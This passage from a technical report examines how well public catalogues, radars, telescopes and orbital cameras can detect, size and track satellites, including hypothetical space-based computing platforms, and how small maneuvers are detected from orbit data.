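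Hickson and colleagues attribute the result to "incompleteness, or inaccuracy" of the public orbits. They used the element set closest in time for each object, but they don't give their tolerances for a match, so their figures don't show how much each cause contributed. They also couldn't measure how bright the unmatched objects were, because a fast object leaves a fainter streak than a slow one of the same brightness, and they didn't know the objects' speeds without their orbits. Some of the unmatched streaks were fairly bright, while the faintest was 6.4 times fainter than the faintest matched one. The 48 percent is good evidence that the catalogue has gaps, but it is little help in judging whether any missing object is as large as a platform.

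#### Two looks at the geostationary region

Blake, Chote and colleagues designed the survey in *DebrisWatch I* specifically for GEO. They used the Isaac Newton Telescope on La Palma, which has a 2.54 m mirror, for eight nights in September 2018. They held the telescope still relative to the ground, took seven ten-second exposures at each of 552 positions, and counted an object only if it appeared in at least two exposures. The survey reached magnitude 21, which corresponds to a matt sphere about 10 cm across with a reflectivity of 0.1.

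An optical survey recorded 226 tracks, of which 129 moved like objects in roughly circular orbits near GEO. The public catalogue had matches for 85 percent of all tracks brighter than magnitude 15, but only 1 percent of the fainter ones. Magnitude 15 corresponds to a matt sphere about 1.4 m across, which is close to the catalogue's size cut-off in GEO.

A faint satellite from a public launch would have much more than a 1 percent chance of entering the catalogue. Most faint objects near GEO are probably fragments that nobody announced, and these lower the overall figure. The 15 percent of bright tracks without a match are more relevant to a large platform. Blake and colleagues don't identify them. Restricted military satellites are an obvious candidate, since many are large and use GEO, but lost objects and matching errors are also possible.

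Brightness also did not reliably indicate size. Over 45 percent of the unmatched tracks with a usable brightness record varied by more than four magnitudes, a factor of 40, within the few minutes of observation. Some objects were visible only when they flashed. These objects were probably tumbling, and a large flat one could look like a small fragment much of the time.

*DebrisWatch II* (Blake, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a technique called blind stacking. The software shifts the exposures to cancel an assumed direction and speed of motion, combines them and looks for a bright spot. It repeats this for every plausible motion. This can reveal objects too faint to stand out in a single exposure. In a simulation, stacking nine exposures raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.29 to 0.84, and adding up the light along the object's streak raised it to 2.59.

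The reanalysis reached about one magnitude deeper and found 25 new tracks, none of which matched the public catalogue. It also included images of the same parts of the sky from a commercial 36 cm telescope, in which stacking extended the detection limit by about two magnitudes and found 62 more objects. Cheap telescopes may therefore be able to detect much of the unlisted population near GEO if the computing is funded.

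Break-ups offer another way to measure the gap, because observers know when one has happened and can search for the pieces. *DebrisWatch II* compares the number of fragments in the public catalogue with the number reported by survey teams for nine break-ups in high orbits since 2017. After the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, observers reported more than 500 fragments, and the catalogue has 36. For a rocket stage that broke up in March 2019, they reported more than 250, and the catalogue has one. Over all nine events, the catalogue has 380 of at least 1,783 reported fragments, or at most 21 percent. For another stage of the same type, however, it has 214 of about 250, so the gap can't be due to fragment size alone.

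Many of these detections also cannot be catalogued, because they did not yield an orbit that would let observers find the object again. The Isaac Newton Telescope observed each object for between 45 seconds and just under four minutes. When Blake and colleagues tried to compute orbits from these observations, their first method worked for about 18 percent of them, and a better starting guess raised this to 38 percent. Most of the failures involved very short observations.

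### Why two lists can agree and both be incomplete

LeoLabs (2025) says it tracks 99.3 percent of the objects in the US military's public catalogue, including 99.96 percent of the satellites and 98.56 percent of the debris. Its own catalogue held nearly 25,000 objects at the time. The percentages presumably refer to objects in low Earth orbit, where its radars work. LeoLabs' product page *Space Domain Awareness* gives the 99.3 percent figure under the heading "complete".

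LeoLabs misses only four in every 10,000 satellites in the catalogue, which is impressive. This shows that a commercial radar network can track nearly everything the Space Force lists in low orbit, so LeoLabs is a useful check on the accuracy of those entries. But these figures are shares of the public catalogue, so they don't measure how many objects the catalogue itself leaves out. Suppose that 40,000 objects above a certain size exist and the catalogue contains 25,000 of them. A company that tracked 99.3 percent of the catalogue and nothing else would track 24,825 objects, or 62 percent of what exists.

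Two lists can in principle reveal how many objects are missing from both. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. For lists of n₁ and n₂ objects with m objects in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

If the first list has 25,000 objects and an independent survey finds 1,000 objects, 800 of which are on the list, the estimated total is 25,000 × 1,000 / 800 = 31,250. The first list would be 80 percent complete.

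The formula gives an implausible answer for LeoLabs. Since m is 0.993n₁, n₁ cancels and N is n₂/0.993, or about 25,200. LeoLabs would then be missing fewer than 200 objects in all of LEO. ESA's model has 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm, the size LeoLabs' main radars are meant to track. Some of these are in higher orbits, but far too few to explain the difference.

The formula fails because it assumes that an object's presence on one list has no effect on its chance of being on the other. A steered radar needs to know where to point, and the public catalogue is a free source of predictions. Let a be the chance that the second list includes an object already on the first, and b the chance that it includes one that is not. If N is the true total, the second list has an + b(N - n) objects, where n is the length of the first list, and the two have an in common. Putting these into the formula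 gives

estimated total = n + (b/a)(N - n)

The formula counts only a fraction b/a of the N - n objects missing from the first list. If listed objects are ten times as likely as missing ones to be on the second list, the estimate leaves out nine-tenths of the missing objects. If the second list contains nothing that is missing from the first, b is zero and the first list appears complete.

The same error can occur even if neither list guides the other, because large, bright objects are easier for every sensor to detect. Comparing objects of similar brightness reduces the problem. *DebrisWatch I* does this by splitting objects at magnitude 15.

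The liquid mirror survey avoids the bias that comes from using the catalogue to aim a telescope, because its telescope always points straight up. Inaccurate orbits cause the opposite error, hiding true matches and making the estimated total too high. The catalogue listed about 27,000 objects at the time, and 43 of the survey's 83 streaks were matched to it, so the formula gives a total of 52,000. If half of the 40 unmatched streaks came from listed objects with inaccurate orbits, the true number of matches would be 63 and the total only about 36,000. Both estimates are also weighted towards the kinds of object that the telescope sees best.

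LeoLabs could give more informative figures by reporting how many of the objects it tracks are missing from the public catalogue, and how many of those its radars found without prior information about their positions.

### Beyond geostationary orbit

The catalogue is much sparser above GEO. *A dynamical coherency gate for state recovery* found just over one hundred catalogued objects there in May 2025, with few observations and irregular updates. Satellites in these orbits can take days or weeks to complete an orbit, so sensors get fewer good opportunities to observe them, and the pull of the Moon and Sun changes their orbits in ways that are hard to predict. The published element sets are also less accurate, with typical errors of tens of kilometres in GEO and in very elongated orbits.

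An object can stay missing for decades even when nobody is hiding it. NASA's science satellite OGO-1, launched in 1964, travelled out to about 40 percent of the Moon's distance. Its launch and original orbit were public, but public element sets stop in about 1971 and resume about 30 years later. Early forecasts had it falling back to Earth by the early 1980s, but it stayed in orbit until August 2020.

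Objects that escape the Earth are tracked less well. McDowell (2025), in *2005 VL1 is not Venera-2*, counts 345 known artificial objects in orbit around the Sun, most of which nobody has tracked for many years. Astronomers searching for asteroids occasionally find one by accident. In January 2025 they announced an asteroid, 2018 CN41, which turned out to be the Tesla car that SpaceX launched in 2018. These searches cover much of the sky and detect faint objects, so they might well find a large platform far from the Earth, but astronomers would probably assume at first that it was natural.

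There is little reason to put a computing platform at the Moon's distance, except to hide it or to serve users near the Moon. A signal would take about 2.6 seconds to reach the ground and return, which would rule out some uses but matter little for training a model. The platform would look about five magnitudes fainter than in GEO, and its radar echo would be 13,000 times weaker.

### What this means for the three platforms

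All three platforms are far larger than the catalogue's minimum size for objects in LEO. About half a percent of intact objects in LEO and elsewhere are lost, but that figure covers only objects that somebody has already listed. Still, the low loss rate and the platforms' strong radar echoes make it unlikely that any of them would be missing from the military's own records for long. The public record is less dependable because the Space Force can withhold an orbit or leave an object of unknown origin in its analyst files.

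In GEO and beyond, the catalogue's completeness depends on how bright objects are. The table gives each platform's magnitude for a matt array facing both the Sun and the observer, and its magnitude if it were 60 times fainter, as the Starlink measurements suggest it could be.

| | Small (1 kW) | Medium (100 kW) | Large (10 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In GEO | 13.5 to 17.9 | 8.5 to 12.9 | 3.5 to 7.9 |
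| At the Moon's distance | 18.6 to 23.0 | 13.6 to 18.0 | 8.6 to 13.0 |

The medium and large platforms in GEO are brighter than magnitude 15, and 85 percent of tracks in that range matched the catalogue. An unlisted object that bright would be unusual, and a survey could pick it out for a closer look. The small platform could be brighter or fainter than magnitude 15. At magnitude 17.9, it would be among objects that almost never match a catalogue entry, most of them debris, and an observer would have no obvious reason to examine it further.

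At the Moon's distance, even the medium platform could be as faint as the small one in GEO, and there would be a much larger volume of space to search. Its absence from the public catalogue would therefore be very weak evidence that it did not exist.

Splitting the large platform into ten thousand small satellites in LEO would not hide much of it. If they went missing from the catalogue at the same rate as other active satellites, about 30 would be missing at any time. A count of the fleet based on catalogue entries would therefore be about 0.3 percent too low. That error is probably much smaller than the error in estimating how much computing each satellite can do.

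## Measuring an object's size, shape and mass

A count of satellites is a poor guide to computing capacity without an estimate of each satellite's size. Most radars and telescopes register a satellite only as a point, so analysts have to work from the strength of its echo, its brightness or small changes in its orbit. NASA (2023) calls echo strength and brightness "surrogate measurements" because converting either to a size requires a model. A few instruments produce images, which are far more accurate.

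### Size from a radar echo

Radar cross-section is expressed in square metres, but it can be thousands of times larger or smaller than the object's physical area. *Measuring Radar Cross Section of Common Spacecraft Materials*, by Headstream, Manis and colleagues, explains that radar cross-section depends on the object's material, its angle to the beam, the area facing the radar and the object's size compared with the wavelength.

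The simplest case is a metal sphere of diameter D. If D is much larger than the wavelength λ, the cross-section σ is the area of the sphere's outline, πD²/4. If D is much smaller than λ, σ is 9π⁵D⁶/(4λ⁴), which drops quickly as the sphere shrinks. In between, waves that travel round the back of the sphere interfere with those reflected from the front. The cross-section therefore rises and falls as the sphere grows, so a single echo can fit several sizes.

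NASA's Size Estimation Model replaces this wavy curve with a smooth one. In 1990 and 1991, researchers measured the radar echoes of 39 pieces of debris and debris-like objects in a laboratory, and NASA fitted a curve to the results. The model gives a "characteristic length", the average of an object's largest dimensions along three perpendicular axes. With z = σ/λ², the conversion is

- D = √(4σ/π) if z is above 5
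- D = λ(4z/9π⁵)^(1/6) if z is below 0.03
- a value from a table if z is in between.

A tenfold error in the radar cross-section changes the estimated size by a factor of 3.2 for a large object, but only 1.5 for a very small one. Spacecraft materials have changed since the original measurements behind NASA's model for estimating size from radar data, so NASA is updating it using fragments of DebriSat, a realistic mock satellite that researchers shattered in 2014.

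Headstream and colleagues prepared for the update by measuring simple shapes. In one test, they compared a metal sphere 2.4 cm across with a round metal plate 3 cm across, which has a slightly smaller characteristic length. The sphere's echo was the same from every angle, while the plate's was much stronger face-on than edge-on and averaged about twice as strong as the sphere's over all the angles tested. Material mattered less in another test, where a carbon-fibre rod and a copper rod of the same size gave similar echoes even though copper conducts electricity thousands of times better.

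Averaging over angles works reasonably well for a cloud of tumbling fragments, but is much less reliable for a satellite that holds its array in a fixed direction. A perfectly flat metal plate of area A, seen face-on at wavelength λ, has a radar cross-section of 4πA²/λ². For the medium reference platform's 330-square-metre array and a 10 cm wavelength, this is about 140 million square metres, which NASA's formula would convert to an object 13 km across. The peak would be only about a third of a degree wide, and a real array isn't flat enough to produce the full peak. From most other angles, the size estimate would be too small. For example, a cross-section of 33 square metres, a tenth of the array's area, gives 6.5 m, while the array's true characteristic length is about 17 m.

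In *Processing Space Fence Radar Cross-Section Data to Produce Size and Mass Estimates*, Baars and Hall, who work on collision warnings for NASA, measured how large the errors are. They used more than 45 million Space Fence measurements, an average of about 1,700 per object. They discarded data from any day when the radar misjudged any of three calibration spheres by more than about 40 percent, then removed each object's data from months when its echoes differed from its usual ones. For small satellites of known size, the estimates were accurate to within roughly a factor of three.

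A factor of three in length is a factor of nine in area. The factor of three may not hold for larger objects, because the satellites in the comparison had a radius of at most 35 cm and NASA designed the model for debris no larger than 20 cm. Even the small platform is well outside both ranges.

According to *Radar Cross Section of Orbital Debris Objects*, the radar cross-sections recorded for a catalogued object usually vary between echoes over a range and form a characteristic pattern. A wide range would be a reason to suspect that the object is flat or elongated, but it would not give the object's dimensions.

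### Size from brightness

The brightness of a matt object depends on its reflectivity multiplied by its area. The medium platform's array, 18 m on a side with a reflectivity of 0.1, would be as bright as a white panel 6.4 m on a side (41 square metres) with a reflectivity of 0.8. A telescope that measures only their total light can't distinguish them.

Shiny surfaces can cause even larger errors. If the medium platform were 60 times fainter than a matt plate, as Starlink satellites often are, an analyst who treated it as a matt plate would estimate its area at 5.5 square metres.

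In low orbit, radar can help separate the two cases. Painting a panel black makes it fainter to a telescope but may hardly change its radar echo, so an object with a strong radar echo relative to its brightness is probably large and dark or has a shiny surface that reflects sunlight elsewhere. Few radars can provide this comparison for objects in GEO.

### Rotation and shape from light curves

A light curve is a record of an object's brightness over time. A tumbling rocket stage brightens when its side faces the telescope and dims when its end does. The time between repeats of this pattern gives the rotation period, although a cylinder shows its side twice per turn, so the true period may be twice the apparent one. If the object has a uniform matt surface, a large swing in brightness also means it is elongated or flat.

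In principle, a light curve can give a more detailed shape. Kobayashi and Frueh (2026), in *3D Shape Recovery of Human-Made Space Objects from Light Curves*, divide an object's surface into small flat facets. Each facet that is both sunlit and visible contributes

A × f × cos α × cos β

to the brightness, where A is its area, f describes how its surface reflects light in the observer's direction, and α and β are its tilts away from the Sun and the observer. Doubling every area and halving every f leaves the light curve unchanged. Without knowing the reflectivity, then, an analyst can recover only an object's proportions.

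Different combinations of shape, orientation and surface can also produce the same light curve, so Kobayashi and Frueh treated the object's rotation and reflectivity as known and considered only convex shapes (those without hollows). They simulated light curves for seven shapes and scored each reconstruction by the volume it shared with the true object, divided by the volume covered by either. With noise of about 3 percent, their method scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.62 for an older method. Raising the noise to 10 percent lowered their method's average only to 0.85.

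Flat plates had the lowest score, about 0.70, which matters because solar arrays are flat plates. The score is partly misleading because a small error in the position of a thin plate's face changes its volume a lot. The plate's reconstruction was about as accurate as those of the other shapes when measured by the distance between the true and reconstructed surfaces. The larger problem is that an observer would not normally know an undeclared platform's orientation and reflectivity in advance.

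Astronomers have long used light curves to estimate the shapes of asteroids. Satellites are harder, according to *Attitude Estimation from Photometric Data using Gaussian Process Regression* (2026), because they have hollows and mirror-like surfaces, while asteroid models usually assume a convex, matt body. The paper estimates a satellite's orientation with a statistical model of its light curve that needs no information about shape or surface. Another approach adjusts the orientation in a theoretical model until the predicted light curve fits the measured one. *Attitude Estimation of Falcon 9 Rocket Body Based on Photometric Characteristics* (2026) reports that this takes about 15 seconds.

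This method is poorly suited to a working satellite. The satellite would keep its solar array pointed at the Sun, so a telescope would view it from a limited range of angles, and many different shapes could fit the measurements. Even a loss of control might be hard to notice. A rough calculation in *Daytime Photometry of Starlink Satellites with the Huntsman Telescope Pathfinder* (2025) predicted only subtle changes in brightness during one pass of a rotating Starlink satellite.

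### Mass from drag and sunlight

Observers on the ground infer a satellite's mass from how air and sunlight change its orbit. Both push a light object with a large area off course more than a compact, heavy one, so measuring the change in orbit gives the ratio of area to mass. Dividing an independent estimate of the area by this ratio gives the mass.

In low orbit, air drag slows an object by

a = ½ρv²C × A/m

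where ρ is the air's density, v the object's speed, A the area facing the direction of travel and m the mass. C is the drag coefficient, which Baars and Hall take to be between 2.1 and 2.9. The density is less certain because it varies greatly with solar activity. Analysts can reduce that error by comparing the object with a satellite of known area and mass in a similar orbit.

Suppose the medium platform has its estimated mass of 1.4 tons. At 600 km, where the air's density is very roughly 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic metre, its behaviour would depend on how it flew:

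| | Array facing the direction of travel | Array edge-on |
|---|---|---|
| Area facing the air | 330 m² | 10 m² (assumed) |
| Area-to-mass ratio | 0.24 m²/kg | 0.007 m²/kg |
| Altitude lost per day | About 270 m | About 8 m |

The area used to estimate mass has to be the area that faces the air. An array in a dawn-dusk orbit flies edge-on. If an analyst correctly measured the whole array at 330 square metres but combined that area with the ratio for edge-on flight, the estimated mass would be 46 tons, which is 33 times too high.

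Baars and Hall tested this method on 541 box-shaped satellites, using Space Fence echoes to estimate their areas. The resulting masses could be about four times too high or ten times too low. Much of that error presumably comes from the areas, because a threefold error in length becomes a ninefold error in area.

Far above the atmosphere, the push comes from sunlight, which exerts about 4.5 millionths of a newton on each square metre of a surface that absorbs it, and up to twice that if the surface reflects it straight back. If the reflectivity of an array facing the Sun is unknown, the estimate of its area-to-mass ratio is therefore uncertain by at most a factor of two, much less than an estimate of its area from brightness.

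In GEO, sunlight would accelerate the medium platform by about one millionth of a metre per second squared. This would gradually turn a circular orbit into an ellipse, raising its highest point and lowering its lowest by nearly 2 km a day at first. One arcsecond at that distance is 175 m, so a good telescope could measure the change within a few days. A conventional communications satellite has an area-to-mass ratio of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 square metres per kilogram, about a tenth of the platform's. Observers could therefore notice that the platform had an unusually large array for its mass, even without knowing its area.

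Calculating the mass itself still requires the area. Suppose observers have correctly measured the ratio as 0.24 and try to get the area from brightness:

| Assumption about the array | Estimated area | Estimated mass |
|---|---|---|
| Matt, reflectivity 0.05 | 660 m² | 2.8 tons |
| Matt, reflectivity 0.1 | 330 m² | 1.4 tons |
| Matt, reflectivity 0.2 | 165 m² | 0.7 tons |
| Reflectivity 0.1, but the real array is 60 times fainter than a matt one | 5.5 m² | 23 kg |

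Thruster firings complicate both methods. If an operator corrects the orbit once a week, observers have several days between firings to measure the object's unpowered motion. Continuous thrust from a small electric engine could cancel the drag or the push from sunlight, and observers would then need to know the thrust to work out the mass.

### Radar images

An imaging radar separates the echoes from different parts of a satellite. If one part is a distance d farther away than another, its echo arrives 2d/c later, where c is the speed of light. A signal with a bandwidth of B hertz can separate echoes about 1/B seconds apart, so the smallest difference in distance the radar can resolve is

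d = c/2B

The other dimension of the image comes from the satellite's rotation relative to the radar. One side approaches while the other recedes, which shifts the frequencies of their echoes slightly. If the satellite turns through an angle Δθ (in radians) during the measurement, the resolution across the beam is λ/(2Δθ). Neither formula includes the distance to the satellite, so the image of a more distant satellite can be just as sharp, although it requires a more powerful radar.

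The Haystack Ultrawideband Satellite Imaging Radar (HUSIR), run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts, joined the American surveillance network in February 2014. Czerwinski and Usoff (2014), in *Development of the Haystack Ultrawideband Satellite Imaging Radar*, compare it with the laboratory's earlier radars:

| Radar | Year | Bandwidth | c/2B | Published resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCOR | 1970 | 0.5 GHz | 30 cm | 50 cm |
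| Haystack Long-Range Imaging Radar | 1978 | 1 GHz | 15 cm | 25 cm |
| Haystack Auxiliary Radar | 1993 | 2 GHz | 7.5 cm | 13 cm |
| HUSIR | 2014 | 8 GHz | 1.9 cm | About 3 cm |

The published resolutions are consistently about 1.7 times coarser than those the formula gives, probably because the software blurs the signal slightly to suppress false echoes beside strong ones.

Germany's Tracking and Imaging Radar (TIRA), near Bonn, has a 34 m antenna and takes images at a frequency of 16.7 GHz. Its operator, the research institute Fraunhofer FHR, keeps some of the radar's parameters classified and does not give the bandwidth in its 2024 description, *The Future of Radar Space Observation in Europe*. The same paper gives the typical bandwidth of high-power radar amplifiers as 5 to 15 percent of their frequency. For TIRA, that would be 0.8 to 2.5 GHz, or a theoretical resolution of 6 to 18 cm.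 *High-resolution radar imaging of space objects*, by Anger, Jirousek and colleagues, gives a bandwidth of 4.4 GHz and a resolution of 3.4 cm for IoSiS, the German Aerospace Center's experimental radar.

TIRA's images can show what has happened to a satellite as well as its size. In November 2021 Russia destroyed its old satellite Cosmos 1408 with a missile. Two weeks later TIRA imaged the largest remaining piece, which was spinning at about 90 degrees per second. The image showed that its solar panels, boom and antennas were gone.

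Radar images are easy to misread. An analyst has to estimate the satellite's rotation from the radar data, and an error in that estimate stretches or squeezes the image sideways. Parts at different heights can appear at the same spot in a flat image, and waves that bounce around inside an instrument can create false features. Smooth surfaces may not appear at all. When TIRA imaged a Centaur rocket stage, most of the middle was dark because its surface reflected the waves away from the radar. A flat solar array could disappear in the same way, but its frame and corners would probably still show its dimensions.

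Czerwinski and Usoff report a rule of thumb that analysts need 20 to 30 resolution cells across an object to determine its shape. At HUSIR's resolution, the small platform's 1.8 m array would be 60 cells wide. Fraunhofer FHR's *High‑Resolution Imaging of Space Objects* warns that the resolution of current systems will soon be too coarse to show critical details on small satellites. The institute is building a new, higher-frequency imaging radar for TIRA.

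HUSIR's finest images are of satellites in low orbit. In GEO, the older Haystack radar, which uses the same antenna, can produce images with 25 cm resolution, and in 2014 it was the only radar that could image satellites at that distance. At that resolution, the medium platform's solar array would be 72 resolution cells wide. A satellite that always faces the Earth hardly turns relative to the radar, which makes its body difficult to image, but a solar array that follows the Sun turns by 15 degrees an hour. At the Haystack radar's 3 cm wavelength, the array would turn far enough in about 14 minutes to be imaged at 25 cm resolution. *Overview of High-Power and Wideband Radar Technology Development at MIT Lincoln Laboratory* (MacDonald, Abouzahra and Stambaugh, 2024) describes plans to extend centimetre-resolution imaging to GEO.

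### Telescope images

Light spreads slightly when it passes through a telescope's aperture, which limits the sharpness of the image. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is 1.22λ/D radians, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the diameter of the telescope's mirror. For a 3.6 m mirror and green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, that is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Multiplying this angle by the distance gives the size of the smallest detail the telescope can resolve, about 9 cm at 500 km and 7 m at 36,000 km.

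Turbulence in the air usually makes images much worse, blurring them to about one arcsecond on a fairly good night, which is 2.4 m at 500 km and 175 m in GEO. Even the large platform's 180 m array would be little more than a blur. To get close to the theoretical limit, a telescope needs adaptive optics, in which a flexible mirror changes shape hundreds of times a second to cancel the distortion.

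With perfect correction, the medium platform's 18 m array in GEO would be fewer than three resolution cells wide, so an observer could tell that it was larger than a point but could not measure its shape. The large platform's array would be 27 cells wide, enough to show its outline clearly. The same telescope could easily show the medium platform's shape in low orbit, though the satellite would cross the sky in a few minutes and be more than 500 km away for most of that time.

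### Images from other satellites

A camera in orbit is above the turbulence and can get much closer to its target. Vantor, an American company formed when Maxar split in 2025, photographs other satellites with its Earth-imaging satellites and sells the images. PGC's *vantor satellite constellation*, a guide from the Polar Geospatial Center in Minnesota, gives the fleet size as ten. Vantor's *Advanced orbital intelligence with centimeter-level clarity* advertises resolutions as fine as 2.5 cm for targets at altitudes of 200 to 1,000 km and any inclination.

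A Starlink satellite failed on 17 December 2025 and began to tumble. *Doomed SpaceX Starlink satellite photographed from orbit* reports that SpaceX asked Vantor for an image and that Vantor's WorldView-3 satellite took one over Alaska the next day. Vantor (2025) reported a resolution of 12 cm from 241 km away. WorldView-3 had also photographed the American satellite Landsat 8 in October 2022. NASA's *Satellite Sees Satellite* gives resolutions of 4.6 to 6.5 cm for those images, taken from 91 to 130 km away. In both cases the resolution is about 5 cm for every 100 km of distance, so WorldView-3 would have to pass within about 50 km of an object to reach the advertised 2.5 cm.

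HEO, an Australian company, takes similar pictures with cameras on its partners' satellites. HEO's *Non-Earth Imaging for Space Sustainability and Space Debris Management* gives 30 to 300 km as the typical distance to the target. The imaging satellite usually doesn't maneuver, and takes the picture when its orbit brings it close to the target. HEO advertises pixels as small as 7.5 cm and coverage up to 800 km, and says it can determine a satellite's size and materials and assess how much power it can generate. According to HEO's *What Is Non-Earth Imaging (NEI)?*, customers can get pictures of hundreds of satellites repeatedly and from different angles.

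Neither company guarantees how often it can reach a particular target, but a simple case gives a rough estimate. If the camera and the target are at similar altitudes in low orbit and their paths cross at right angles, the camera passes a crossing point about 30 times a day. The two would come within 300 km of each other on about 2 percent of those occasions, or once every two days on average. Passes within 100 km would come about once every five days. Some passes would be useless because the target was in shadow or the camera was pointing too close to the Sun, and two satellites with nearly equal orbital periods can go for weeks without a close pass. Ten cameras in suitable orbits would shorten the average wait for a pass within 300 km to hours.

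An image from 241 km would show the medium platform's array about 150 pixels wide. If the image was face-on, or analysts could correct for the angle using several images, the measured area should be accurate to within a few percent. That is far better than the factor-of-nine uncertainty from a radar echo, and it would also greatly improve an estimate of mass.

The table gives the approximate number of resolution cells or pixels across each platform's array. The telescope figures assume perfect correction for the air.

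| Instrument and target | Small (1.8 m) | Medium (18 m) | Large (180 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUSIR, low orbit | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 3.6 m telescope, 500 km away | 19 | 190 | 1,900 |
| WorldView-3, 241 km away | 15 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Older Haystack radar, GEO | 7 | 72 | 720 |
| 3.6 m telescope, GEO | 0.3 | 3 | 27 |

The small platform in GEO is the only object for which none of these instruments comes close to providing the 20 cells that analysts want. A camera as sharp as WorldView-3's would have to pass within about 180 km of it to put 20 pixels across the array. The US military's GSSAP satellites already inspect objects near GEO, and the company HEO has announced a camera for commercial inspections there. In either case, someone would first have to select this satellite for inspection.

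## Detecting maneuvers

Observers rarely see a satellite fire its thrusters, so they usually infer a maneuver when the satellite is farther from its predicted position than measurement and model errors can explain. Whether they can detect a small maneuver therefore depends on how accurate the prediction was.

Detecting that a satellite has maneuvered, measuring the maneuver, and doing either soon enough to react are different tasks, and a method can be good at one but poor at the others.

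### The effect of a small push

Suppose a satellite in a circular orbit at 550 km fires a thruster and gains 1 cm/s in its direction of travel. Its speed v is about 7.6 km/s, and the orbit's mean radius a grows by

Δa = 2aΔv/v

or about 18 m, which is very hard to measure directly. But a larger orbit takes longer, so the satellite falls behind its predicted position by 3πΔa, or 172 m, on each lap. It completes 15 laps a day and is 2.6 km behind after 24 hours. On average, the displacement after a time t is simply 3Δv × t.

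Pushes in other directions are much harder to notice because their effects don't build up. A sideways push of 1 cm/s tilts the orbit slightly, so the satellite swings about 9 m to either side of its old path. A push of the same size straight up or down shifts it along its path by at most 36 m.

The table compares the displacement from the forward push with the prediction errors that Buitrago Montenegro measured in the public orbits of the radar satellite ICEYE-X36 and the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612. A value of 2 means that the displacement is twice the 95th-percentile error.

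| Time after the push | Displacement | Multiple of ICEYE-X36's error | Multiple of Cosmos 2612's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.65 km | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 12 hours | 1.3 km | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 day | 2.6 km | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 days | 5.2 km | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 days | 7.8 km | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 7 days | 18 km | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Buitrago Montenegro counts a departure as a maneuver only if it is more than three times the prediction error. In 5,087 comparisons without a maneuver, the largest departure was 2.25 times the error. By this rule, the push would be detectable after a day or two for Cosmos 2612 but never quite detectable for ICEYE-X36. The displacement grows in proportion to time, but the prediction error grows faster, so an observer who waited a week would miss the push in both cases.

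At first, the errors that Jankovic measured would hide the effect of the push on a Starlink satellite. After five hours, the push would have moved the satellite only about 0.5 km, while the public orbit is typically off by about 1 km.

More accurate orbit estimates allow earlier detection. A commercial radar service that knows a satellite's position to within 200 m could in principle detect the push after a few hours. The military doesn't publish the smallest maneuver it can detect with its internal orbit data.

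### Comparing successive orbits

The simplest method uses only public element sets. An analyst calculates the orbit's semi-major axis, a, from each set, looks for jumps, and converts them into changes in velocity with Δv = vΔa/2a, where v is the orbital speed. Jankovic treated a jump of more than 100 m as a sign that a Starlink satellite had maneuvered. A 100 m jump corresponds to a change of about 5.5 cm/s, so a change of 1 cm/s would go undetected.

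Buitrago Montenegro sets a separate threshold for each satellite, based on its own history. The software measures changes in the orbit's size and tilt, and the distance between the position predicted from the old element set and the position in the new one. It flags any change more than five times the satellite's normal scatter. For ICEYE-X36 it flagged 23 events in nearly seven months, with a median size of 3 cm/s. These could be small adjustments or noise, and public data isn't enough to tell which. The largest change for Cosmos 2612 was clearly not noise, because it was about 22,000 times the satellite's normal scatter.

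Some maneuvers are easier to detect by comparing satellites with each other than by looking for changes in altitude. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) compares each satellite with others in its shell, the group that shares its altitude and inclination. This reveals phasing moves, in which a satellite shifts forwards or backwards relative to its neighbours. About 92 percent of the detected phasing moves came with no clear change in altitude. This is plausible because an altitude change of 18 m is enough to move a satellite by kilometres a day.

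When two satellites pass close to each other, the same data can show which one maneuvered. Cosmos 2612 came within 800 m of ICEYE-X36 on 18 October 2026. Buitrago Montenegro used orbits from before the encounter to predict where one satellite would have been without maneuvers, and combined this prediction with the other's observed path. In every test that started at least two days before the encounter, leaving out Cosmos 2612's maneuvers produced a discrepancy of 29 to 367 times the expected error. Leaving out any maneuvers by ICEYE-X36 never produced a discrepancy of more than 1.2 times that error. Buitrago Montenegro revised the rule for deciding which satellite was responsible after seeing the first results, but the large margins make this less of a concern.

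### Tracking without a break

A network that follows one satellite continuously can check for maneuvers as each measurement arrives. It normally uses a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one and corrects its estimate of the orbit. The filter also calculates how large its prediction errors should be. To test for a maneuver, it squares each prediction error, divides by the expected squared error and adds the results. If two telescopes each supply two angles, the total should average about 4 while the satellite coasts. A total of 30 is so unlikely for a coasting satellite that the filter flags a maneuver.

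Another approach runs several models of the satellite's motion at once. One assumes the satellite is coasting, and another allows for sudden changes in speed. The software keeps a running probability for each model and declares a maneuver when the second becomes more likely than the first. But the method requires an assumed maneuver rate, and outsiders do not know the true rate. If the assumed rate is too low, the software misses small maneuvers, and if the rate is too high, there are too many false alarms.

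Some versions adjust the assumed rate automatically, using the models' results. Han, Choi and Kong (2026) identify a problem with this in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*. The software keeps blending the models' estimates, so after a maneuver the coasting model gets pulled towards the new orbit. Its errors stay small, and the evidence of a maneuver disappears. Han and colleagues therefore add a separate coasting filter that the blending can't affect, and use its errors to adjust the rate.

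They tested the methods in a simulation of four telescopes in low orbit observing a geostationary satellite. Each telescope took a measurement every minute when it had a suitable view, with an error of about 4 arcseconds. The table shows how often each method detected a push along the satellite's track, with the median delay in brackets. They ran the simulation 50 times for each size of push and 500 times without a push.

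| Method | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 10 m/s | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one filter's errors | 2% | 56% (151 min) | 98% (15 min) | 100% (5 min) | 2% |
| Two models, fixed maneuver rate | 6% | 6% | 16% | 100% (4 min) | 11% |
| Two models plus a separate filter | 12% | 80% (107 min) | 100% (9 min) | 100% (4 min) | 3% |

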